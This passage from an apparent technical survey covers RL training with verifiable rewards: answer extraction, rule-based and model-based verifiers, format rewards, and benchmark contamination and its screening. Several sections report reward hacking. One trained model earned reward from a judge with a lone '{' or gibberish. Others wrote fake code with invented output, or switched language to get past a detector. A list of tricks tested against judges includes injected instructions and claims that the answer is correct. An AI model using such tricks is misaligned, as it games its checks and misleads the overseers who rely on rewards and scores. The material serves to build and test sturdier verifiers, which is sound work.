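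Their alternative keeps the answer options and improves the wrong ones (distractors) over seven rounds. In each round, a model generates a new distractor, which replaces the weakest existing one only if the model being trained picks the new one more often. Another check rejects distractors that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" beside "vitamin B1". This happened for 222 of 5,000 medical questions, so without the check, the data would contain false negatives, where a correct answer is marked wrong. The procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the RL training.

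The researchers then trained on medical exam questions and averaged the scores on five medical benchmarks:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLVR) | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten by a model as open questions | 40.4% | 50.5% |
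| Multiple choice with improved distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Improved distractors beat the best conversion by 1.7 and 1.0 points. However, four of the five benchmarks are multiple choice, which favours training on multiple choice. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks for short answers. Llama scored 78.0% on it before any RL, 78.8% after training on rewritten questions and 77.6% after training with improved distractors. Qwen2 did best with improved distractors even on PubMedQA. The results support keeping the options if the goal is to do well on multiple-choice exams. They don't settle the choice for a model that must answer open questions, and for Llama every kind of conversion beat the original multiple-choice questions on average.

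### Free-form answers and the integer shortcut

Lucky guesses are rare with free-form answers, but the same correct answer can be written in many ways. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *DAPO* by having a language model rewrite each question so that its answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This produced about 17,000 problems whose answers a simple program can check.

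Their worked example asks for the smallest possible x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and lists the answer as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question adds that the answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and asks for k + m + n, with 19 as the new answer key.

The first problem is that the rewritten question reveals the form of the answer, which a solver previously had to discover. The second is that a wrong expression can have the right sum, as it does in this example. Completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The listed answer is wrong, but 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19, so a model that derived the wrong expression would earn the full reward. A correct expression can also earn nothing. The value 11 − √72 is correct and has the requested form, since the question doesn't require a simplified root, but it leads to a sum of 84.

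Whole-number answers also narrow what the model practises writing. DAPO's data could teach the same habit of writing bare digits that Chang and colleagues saw after training on GSM8K. The main result, Qwen2.5-32B's rise from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, doesn't test for this habit because every AIME answer is a whole number. Yu and colleagues measured how much each change to the algorithm contributed, but not the effect of rewriting problems to have whole-number answers. Keeping some problems whose answers are fractions, expressions or negative numbers would be an easy precaution.

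### Finding the answer

A strict extractor looks for one marker in one place. *InfoMem* (2026) describes verl's default settings, which keep only the last 300 characters of the response and take the last box in them. A response without a box there gets no reward. The program then strips dollar signs, percentage signs, spaces and similar characters and compares the boxed answer with the reference answer as strings. This is fast and makes the model give one final answer. But if the model explains its answer at length after boxing it, the box can fall outside the last 300 characters and the response gets no reward.

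A tolerant extractor accepts answers in several formats. The recipe in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) looks first for a box, then for phrases such as "The answer is", and if it finds neither, passes on the whole response. Correct answers then earn a reward wherever they appear, which removes most of the pressure on the model to use one marker. When Chang and colleagues dropped the marker requirement, most of the gain seen under strict scoring disappeared.

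Passing the whole response to a grader is risky because the response can mention the right answer without giving it as the final answer, and a lenient grader may credit it anyway. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a model-based grader on responses with no final answer. The grader wrongly credited 15.1% of them without a rule-based check behind it, and a smaller share with the check. Its accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only on those would have missed the difference.

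A reasonable compromise is to accept a short list of explicit answer markers and give no reward to a response that uses none of them. If a response has two markers with different answers, such as −50 in a box and 50 after hash signs, the extractor should reject it rather than pick whichever answer matches the key. This is a suggestion, and nobody seems to have compared it with the alternatives in training.

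### Comparing the answer with the key

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three common rule-based verifiers on responses to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. People who checked 1,000 of those judgments almost always agreed with them. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers also rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set.

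The rejections increase with the model's ability, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to parse. They are also more common outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, Hugging Face's Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

How much these errors matter depends on whether the verifier rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers. With the perfect verifier, two models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. One planted error made the verifier reject correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models first stopped writing the marker and then learned the sums, and they finished about as well as with the perfect verifier. Training still worked even when the verifier rejected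 every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier also accepted answers that were merely close, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving well short of the usual level. They also levelled off early when it accepted any response containing "Certainly". When it accepted any response containing "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

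Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended less on how many wrong answers the checker initially accepted than on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it accompanied correct answers. For example, accepting close answers only on one side of the true value admits fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse results.

False negatives can still do harm. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with a rule-based verifier and 57.3% with one that recognised more correct answers. Longer training didn't close the gap. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the gap on general science was larger, at 3.6 points. This is compatible with the result of the experiment with sums, where the model avoided false negatives by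 writing its answers differently. But if the rules can't recognise any version of the correct answer, every rollout earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Letting a model judge

The better verifier in that comparison was a hybrid in which rules check each answer first and a small language model rechecks only the answers they reject. The hybrid recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. It increased training time by about a quarter. Because the model can only turn rejections into acceptances, any new errors it adds are false positives, though it can still miss correct answers that the rules rejected.

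RL training can teach a model to exploit those false positives. The researchers fine-tuned their judge on labelled examples, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% among cases the rules had rejected. They then used it as the second judge in RL. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same kind of responses fell. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to fool, and the model had learned to earn reward with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

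The researchers next tried 13 such tricks on a range of judges, including empty symbols like the lone brace, instructions to the judge, and openings such as a statement that the answer is correct. The empty symbols fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in 44% of attempts and Qwen2.5-72B in 0.4%. Using a larger model isn't enough by itself to prevent this, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 19%.

Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. xVerify, a 2025 verifier of this kind, accepted each of the main tricks about 1% of the time or less. In an RL run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no late collapse. One explanation is that written reasoning is extra text that a trick can influence. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules wherever they recognise nearly all correct answers, adding a model only where they don't, and preferring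 a model that gives a direct verdict.

Newer recipes still use a model as a judge, but choose a smaller one or give it less to decide. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* uses a dedicated 7-billion-parameter verifier, CompassVerifier, because the much larger judge that prepared its data would be too slow during RL. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* has the judge extract what the response claims and leaves part of the scoring to fixed code. An untrained judge that shows no sign of being gamed in one run may still be exploitable. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no such sign during RL, perhaps because the model in training was too weak to find the trick, but it accepted 24% of the empty symbols afterwards.

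### A separate reward for format

A strict extractor already rewards format indirectly. Many recipes add an explicit term as well, in one of five ways:

- *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) adds a small bonus, weighting accuracy 0.9 and format 0.1.
- *Magistral* (2025), on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, uses format as a gate. A response in the wrong format earns 0 and goes no further, while one in the right format earns 0.1 and goes on to grading.
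- *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a penalty γ, smaller than 1, so that a correct answer in the wrong format still earns something.
- The finance recipe multiplies a format score by 1 for a correct answer and by 0.5 for a wrong one.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics students, multiplies accuracy by format with no credit for wrong answers. Its format score measures whether the solution shown to the student is long enough.

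If a correct answer is worth 1 and format is simply good or bad, the rewards are as follows.

| Design | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format |
|---|---|---|
| Small bonus | 0.9 if the answer is still in a box, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty | 1 − γ | 0 |
| Multiplied, with partial credit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied, without partial credit | 0 | 0 |

The second column matters most on hard problems. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and four have the right format. With a bonus of 0.1, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the well-formatted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale here too. A penalty has the same effect, since the badly formatted rollouts earn −γ and the others 0. Only multiplication without partial credit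 leaves such a group without an update.

The size of the bonus does matter in groups with some correct answers, as *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The model in that paper answers questions about long videos and can request more frames from part of a video before answering, but it must write the request in an exact form. When the researchers included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon almost stopped requesting frames. It could safely get the format reward by answering at once, even with a guess, whereas a malformed request risked losing all the reward.

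A large format reward can make guessing score higher than looking at more frames. Suppose, for illustration, that a guess is right 25% of the time, and looking at more frames raises this to 50% but breaks the format in one attempt out of five. If a correct answer and a good format each earn 1, and a response with a broken format earns 0, guessing averages 1.25 and looking averages 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the format reward is only 0.1, guessing averages 0.35 and looking averages 0.48. With no format reward, the averages are 0.25 and 0.4.

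He and colleagues dropped the format reward because a malformed request already ended the attempt with no accuracy reward. They reported that requests fell but gave no accuracy figure for this comparison. Rewarding requests also failed at first, because the model repeated them pointlessly. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was right stopped the repetition.

A format reward may also be of little use after the first steps of training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for format kept pace with one rewarded for correct answers for about 15 steps, then barely improved, even after 100 steps. If a developer needs a format reward at all, this result suggests switching it off once nearly every rollout has the right format, though the researchers did not test that schedule.

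### Keeping other formats usable

If every prompt asks for a boxed answer and only boxed answers earn a reward, the model can learn to box its answers regardless of whether the prompt asks for it. There are several possible remedies, some much better supported by evidence than others.

Accepting several conventions has the most direct support. Besides the reduction in format gain, Chang and colleagues measured whether training on one format made the model less likely to follow requests for another. In SmolLM2-1.7B, this effect was 64 points when the reward required the marker and −7 when any correct answer counted. The evidence is a single training run of a small model that rarely used the requested formats before training. A tolerant reward also doesn't train the model to follow format requests better, because the reward is the same whether or not the model complies.

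Teaching the format by SFT before RL has mixed results. It held back Xiaomi's MiMo and lowered the accuracy of Chang and colleagues' small models. He and colleagues successfully used SFT with 2,392 examples to teach a video model the form of the frame requests. The model had no other way to learn a command it had never seen, whereas most models have already seen many boxed answers. For an ordinary answer marker, improving the prompt takes less work than SFT. Adding one worked example raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict accuracy on GSM8K to 55.5% without any training, about as much as rewording the request did.

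Varying the requested answer format during training is mostly a proposal. Each problem would request a randomly chosen format, such as a box, hash signs or a JSON field, and the extractor would read only that format. All rollouts in a group would share the request, so those that followed it would have the advantage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) similarly recommends a training signal for every convention that the finished product depends on. The idea fits what is known about how models learn a marker. A proper test would compare it with single-format training over several seeds and include a format left out of training. The test would also need formats that the model already uses sometimes.

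Rewarding compliance as a task in itself is already common. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes tasks in which the model must write every nth word in French or produce JSON that fits a schema given in the prompt. A program checks the result, and the schema changes from task to task. The developers used the instruction tasks not for RL but to select good responses for further training. Whether such tasks would preserve a model's ability to switch answer markers while it trains on mathematics remains untested.

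Developers who have a perfect but resource-intensive verifier can also use it occasionally. In their experiments with sums, Egashira and colleagues repaired most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off by using the accurate verifier in one step out of ten. The run that collapsed needed it in every second step.

### Checks before training

A few hundred responses from the base model can reveal most of these problems in an afternoon. They should use the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit as training.

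1. Take one response to each of about 300 problems and count how many contain an answer that the extractor can find. Try two or three wordings of the prompt and keep the one with the highest count. If the count is still low, expect a large format gain.
2. Read 100 responses that earned 0. Sort them into wrong answers, correct answers that the extractor missed, correct answers that the verifier refused, and responses that hit the length limit. The second and third groups need different repairs.
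3. Read 100 responses that earned 1. Finding no false positives among them is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.
4. Submit bad responses on purpose: an empty box, a single "{", gibberish, an announcement that the answer is correct, a list of every option, and a full solution that never states its answer. None should earn anything. Even a rare success matters, because RL will reinforce it.
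5. Sample eight responses to each of 30 problems and compute the advantages under the planned reward. Count the groups in which format is the only difference between the rollouts, and look for correct answers with a negative advantage.
6. For multiple choice, tally how often the model picks each wrong option and replace those it never picks. Read the reasoning behind some of the correct letters to estimate the rate of undeserved rewards.
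7. Ask for the same answers in a format that training won't reward, and record how often the model complies. Without this figure, nobody can tell later whether RL damaged the ability.

The counts from the first and last checks are worth repeating at every checkpoint. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8% during RL, while accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed. Changing only the share of boxed answers reproduced 94% of the gain.

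## How benchmark questions and answers get into training

Even with a sound answer format and an accurate verifier, a benchmark score can be misleading if the benchmark's questions were in the training data. Questions can enter the data during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text collected largely from the web. They can also enter later, in the worked solutions for SFT or the problem set for RLVR.

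### What the model sees

Suppose the problem about Natalia's clips were a benchmark question, and a web page contained the question, the working and the final "#### 72". A model pretrained on the page learns to predict all of this text. In SFT, the question is usually the prompt, and the model learns to reproduce the working and the answer. In RLVR, the model receives only the question.

| Stage | What the model is given | What it learns to imitate | Where the answer key is |
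|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | whatever the page contains | all of it | in the text |
| SFT | question, solution and answer | solution and answer | in the text |
| RLVR | question | nothing; it writes its own responses | in the checking program |

The SFT text printed in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) contains the question, then the solution, then the answer. The GRPO prompt contains the question and one unrelated example, 2 + 2. The program leaves the true answer out of the prompt and uses it to compute the reward.

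In RLVR, the answer key influences training through the reward, but only if at least one rollout reaches the answer. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model even an answer it would never have produced itself.

### Copies in pretraining text

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Models trained on up to ten copies were about as accurate as models trained on no copies. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped nearly to the maximum. It fell back to the level of models trained on no copies when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, which shows that the gain came from recalling the test set.

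However, the clean models scored about zero. Models with at most 344 million parameters can hardly do competition mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about what a capable model would learn from the same text. The amount of contamination was also very large, since 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text. Training longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Recall of long solutions fell most, because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. This matters for RL because rollouts commonly use a temperature of 1, and RLVR can strengthen a memorised solution only if the model still produces it at that setting.

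A leak's effect on test scores can also seem to disappear during pretraining and then return with later training. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters for 25 billion tokens. Near the start, they inserted five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. SFT or GRPO on clean problems then opened a gap of two to four points in all but one of the reported cases.

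Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance. For a model that solves half of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points. The gap is more believable because it appeared in several models and in both subjects.

After SFT, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as a sign of more general learning. GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so part of the advantage there may come from the leak. HumanEval is a separate set of programming problems, so the advantage there is better evidence of general learning.

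### Twenty sources behind 1.45 million problems

Developers of RL problem sets mostly build them from earlier sets, by filtering, rewriting and merging. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced this reuse through 13 common RLVR datasets and the collections behind them. Their method, ATLAS, works as follows:

1. The researchers read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset to learn its layout, then strip away added instructions so that only questions and answers remain.
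2. A program computes a short code from the text of each question, so that identical questions get identical codes. Going through the datasets in order of release shows where each question first appeared.
3. For questions without an exact match, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Questions with similar lists are candidate matches, which the researchers check by hand.
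4. If more than 1% of the questions remain unmatched, the researchers look for missing sources, add them and repeat the search.

Tracing linked all but about 0.3% of the 1,450,827 problems to twenty sources. Chinese school exercises and a collection of olympiad problems together supply 44% of the total, and synthetic problems supply nearly a third. Some of the other sources are not really original. For example, 5,294 problems are attributed to DAPO because they could not be traced back beyond that dataset.

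Because datasets are reused so heavily, a benchmark question in one large collection can end up in many training sets. NuminaMath-CoT, with 859,000 problems, is a common source. Eurus-2-RL-Data converted NuminaMath-CoT's multiple-choice questions into open ones, and many later datasets reused the converted versions. A leaked question can therefore have a different form by the time a developer downloads it.

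Huang and colleagues compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 training items that were at least 90% similar to a test question. One way this happens is through another benchmark. For example, a MATH-500 question about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta also appears in Omni-MATH, which is included in the DeepScaleR training set. Anyone who trains a model on DeepScaleR and tests it on MATH-500 is therefore testing it on a question from its training data.

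Screening training data for benchmark questions can't catch matches with benchmarks that don't exist yet. DeepMath-103K contains a forum problem about 1,997 real numbers that also appears in BeyondAIME, with the same answer, 189,548. Its developers had screened the dataset, but BeyondAIME wasn't released until later, in June 2025.

Changing the question may not help either. The Big-Math dataset includes a game in which Sir Alex places powers of two on a row of nine cells, and the answer key gives the maximum number of moves as

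$$2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{n}{i} - 1$$

IMO-AnswerBench has the same game with n fixed at 40 and an irrelevant genie added to the story. Putting 40 into the stored formula gives the benchmark's answer, 200,293,447. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9002, so slightly more rewriting would have put the match below the cut-off. The researchers saw many more leaks at a similarity of around 0.8, so the total of 36,148 is probably too low.

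### What cleaning achieved

Huang and colleagues then made a cleaned dataset, DAPO++, by replacing the leaked problems in DAPO's set with problems from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. To choose useful replacements, they trained a separate model on each source and favoured problems that the starting model got wrong and the trained one got right.

They ran 500 steps of GRPO on each dataset and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

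| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepScaleR, with leaks | 14.1% | 24.4% |
| DeepScaleR, cleaned | 14.7% | 26.1% |
| DAPO, with leaks | 14.6% | 29.4% |
| DAPO, cleaned | 15.0% | 29.3% or 29.6% |
| DAPO++ | 15.7% | 29.6% |

In the main comparison, models trained on DAPO++ scored higher than those trained on the cleaned versions of all five existing datasets. But the paper gives two different averages for cleaned DAPO at 8 billion parameters, and the higher one equals the DAPO++ result, so the replacement problems have no clear benefit at that size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the lead is 0.7 points, and the paper gives no error margin.

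The leaked problems didn't raise the average scores. After their removal, the averages fell by at most a tenth of a point and usually rose slightly. The researchers suggest that gains from contaminated data may partly reflect memorised test questions, but these runs don't show it. The models also had little chance to memorise the problems, because at 128 problems per step, 500 steps cover DAPO's 17,000 problems fewer than four times and DeepScaleR's 40,300 fewer than twice.

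### How much each route raises scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared contamination through SFT with contamination through RL. They took half the questions from each of six benchmarks: OlympiadBench, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Minerva Math and AMC 2023. They added these questions to the SFT data, the RL data, both or neither, and removed overlaps with the benchmarks from the clean data.

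For the SFT route, another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. It got 86% of the benchmark questions right within 64 attempts, and where it never succeeded, the researchers used one of its wrong solutions. For the RL route, they mixed the questions and their keys into about 4,100 clean problems and trained with GRPO for one pass. These are the average scores on the six benchmarks:

| SFT data | RL data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
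|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no RL | 38.41% | 33.25% |
| Contaminated | no RL | 47.23% | 40.68% |
| Clean | clean | 40.53% | 35.37% |
| Clean | contaminated | 39.72% | 37.59% |
| Contaminated | clean | 45.55% | 41.68% |
| Contaminated | contaminated | 44.96% | 38.99% |

Contaminated SFT raised Qwen's score by 8.82 points and Llama's by 7.43, and most of that inflation remained after clean RL. Compared with clean RL, contaminated RL had no consistent effect. After clean SFT, it lowered Qwen's score by 0.81 points and raised Llama's by 2.22. After contaminated SFT, it lowered both scores. Llama's 2.22-point rise comes mostly from the two small AIME exams, so it could easily be noise.

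Contaminated SFT data can raise benchmark scores as much as training on many more clean examples. In another test, Wang and colleagues put all the questions from the six benchmarks into Qwen's SFT data. With fewer than 14,000 examples in total, the model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for one trained on 15,000 clean examples. On GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math, it beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

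Leaked material appeared far more often in SFT than in RL, so it would be a mistake to conclude that leaked questions are harmless in RL. Qwen's SFT data contained three copies of each leaked solution, and Llama's contained nine. Training passed over the data five times, for 15 exposures per solution with Qwen and 45 with Llama. In RL, each leaked question came up only twice.

The RL runs were also too short to have much effect. Clean RL after clean SFT added only about two points to either model. Wang and colleagues note that RL for reasoning models typically takes thousands of steps, whereas their standard run had 64. A longer run returns to the same questions many times, and the model gets better at them between passes. A question whose rollouts all scored zero at first may later produce a correct one, and training can then reinforce that answer.

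The researchers extended RL to 280 steps on a smaller model, and its average rose from 28.8% to 31.7%. That model had already seen the benchmark questions in SFT, and they report no comparison with a model that hadn't. A proper test would need two long runs that differ only in whether the benchmark questions are in the RL data.

### Practising on the test questions

Some researchers train on test questions openly. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning to adapt a model to hard new problems without supplied answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

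This training never uses the true answers, but the model is tested on the same questions it trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after 80 rounds of training on the benchmark's 30 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 46.7% to 83.4% after ten rounds of training on that benchmark. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, its accuracy followed nearly the same curve.

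Repeated RL on test questions can greatly raise a model's score on them, but it is less clear how much of the gain is specific to those questions. A model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others, which recall of particular questions can't explain. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, many responses may have hit the 3,072-token limit or buried a correct answer in other text.

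The method can still give mostly correct rewards when the most common answer, which it uses as the key, is wrong. On AIME 2024, that answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong key and correctly received a reward of 0.

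An update can favour a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and eight rollouts give 12 twice, 15 once and five other wrong answers once each. The program takes 12 as the key because it is the most common answer. Five of the eight rewards are correct, since the five other wrong answers get zero. But the two rollouts ending in 12 get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct one gets −0.58, so the update favours 12. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer can gain votes from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes, which are that the model's most likely answer may be wrong or that a small sample may happen to favour another one.

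A score from test-time RL measures how well a model does after training on the test questions, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that hasn't trained on them. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as comparable to those of models trained on large sets of labelled problems but not on the test questions. A fairer baseline is the starting model's own majority vote, which uses the same questions and no answer keys. On AMC, a competition benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that baseline. Training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half would also be fair, as are the researchers' tests on benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on.

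### Accident, tuning and intent

Most of the overlap that ATLAS found could have arisen without anyone meaning to cheat. Developers inherit problems from older collections, and benchmark authors reuse problems already in circulation. Omni-MATH and HARP were released without an official split between training and test questions, so a developer may reasonably include them directly in training data, provided that nobody then reports a score on them or on a benchmark that shares their questions.

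Tuning against a benchmark can inflate scores even though the benchmark's questions never enter the training data. A developer tests many checkpoints or settings on the benchmark and keeps the best, which favours lucky results. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each has an even chance of solving each of the 30 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the best of the ten will score about 64% on average, although their true accuracy is 50%. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem reduces the excess to about 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues chose their checkpoints by MATH-500 scores, so they left MATH-500 out of their averages.

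Finally, Wang and colleagues note that some developers may deliberately add benchmark data to win publicity and rank higher on leaderboards. Their own SFT results show how easily this could be done. Leaked text looks the same whether it was added by accident or on purpose, so finding it in the training data doesn't prove intent. Test-time RL also trains on benchmark questions deliberately, but Zuo and colleagues state which questions they used, so readers can take that into account when judging the scores.

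## Screening the training problems against the benchmarks

Leaked questions spread from one RLVR dataset to the next, so anyone who assembles a training set has to search it for questions that will later be used to test the model. They usually start with the checks that take the least effort: they normalise the text, look for exact matches, compare sequences of words, compare meanings, and then have a model or a person judge the remaining candidates.

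### One problem through every step

Suppose a benchmark contains this question, invented for illustration, with the answer 300:

> A train travels 180 miles in 3 hours. At the same speed, how many miles does it travel in 5 hours?

The training set contains three versions of it:

- The copy has the same words but puts each number between dollar signs, a typesetting convention.
- The paraphrase reads "In three hours a train covers 180 miles. If its speed stays constant, how far does it go in five hours?" The answer is still 300.
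- The changed-number version reads "A train travels 210 miles in 3 hours. At the same speed, how many miles does it travel in 7 hours?" The answer is 490.

Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as those in capitalisation, spacing and typesetting commands. The developer also has to choose which text to compare. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a search that uses only the user's turn or the RL prompt, after removing each dataset's boilerplate. Otherwise, two unrelated problems could match because both end with a request to box the answer.

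After normalisation, an exact comparison finds the copy and nothing else. It is fast and almost never wrong, but one changed word defeats it.

The next test compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The benchmark question has 21 words, so it contains 14 eight-word sequences. The changed-number version contains 8 of them, including "miles in 3 hours at the same speed". The paraphrase contains none, because it never shares more than two words in a row with the original.

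Published rules would treat the changed-number version differently:

- *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for any single matching 8-gram, which would flag it.
- Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, sample about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and drop a training item that contains at least half of them. With 8 of 14, it would go.
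- *MeditronFO* (2026), on medical models, uses a shared 8-gram only to pick candidates. It then aligns the two texts and removes the training item if they differ by no more than half. Here they differ in 2 words out of 21, so it would go as well.
- One rule in Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, requires half of the benchmark question's 13-word sequences. The changed-number version has 3 of 9, so it would stay.

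None of the four would find the paraphrase.

Another way to compare word sequences is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that two texts share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The benchmark question and its changed-number version have a Jaccard similarity of 8/20, or 0.4. Calculating this for every pair would have taken Xin more than three billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of this work. A program applies, say, 128 different scrambling functions to the sequences in a text and keeps the smallest result from each. For any one function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of the 128 results that match estimates that similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then compares only texts that match on a block of these results.

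Jaccard similarity works poorly when the texts differ greatly in length. If a web page has 500 distinct word sequences, including all 14 from the benchmark question, the similarity is below 0.03 even though the page contains the whole question. Many searches therefore also measure the share of the question's sequences that appear in the page, which is 100% in this example.

ATLAS compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. Embeddings can therefore find the paraphrase. But the changed-number version has the same subject and almost the same words as the original, so it may well score higher than the paraphrase. If it does, no cut-off can remove the paraphrase and keep the changed-number version. In long problems, the matching part may be only a small piece of the text, so NVIDIA's search cuts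 texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and uses the highest similarity between any two windows.

In the last step of NVIDIA's search, Claude Opus 4.6 judges a pair of training item and benchmark question if their embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or if the item contains at least half of the question's word sequences. The model writes out its reasoning, chooses one of six labels and rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4. The developers remove an item only if it has a contaminating label and a rating of at least 3. They matched a quarter of the MATH-500 problems to something in their training data, and none of the questions in eight other benchmarks.

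The three versions fare as follows:

| Test | Copy | Paraphrase | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | yes | no | no |
| Shared 8-word sequences | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Shared 13-word sequences | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Embedding similarity | highest | probably high | probably high |
| Same final answer | yes | yes | no |
| NVIDIA's label | direct copy | paraphrase | method leakage |

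Comparing final answers takes almost no compute and separates the last two columns here. It isn't enough by itself, since thousands of unrelated problems also have the answer 300.

### Xin's audit of eight removal rules

Developers usually report how many items they removed but not how many of those removals were correct. Xin measured this for 16 open RLVR mathematics datasets, including DAPO, DeepScaleR, DeepMath-103K and Big-Math. The datasets together hold 1,673,514 items, counting a problem once for each dataset that contains it. Xin compared these items with the 1,949 questions of six benchmarks: MATH-500, the GSM8K test set, AMC 2023, and AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

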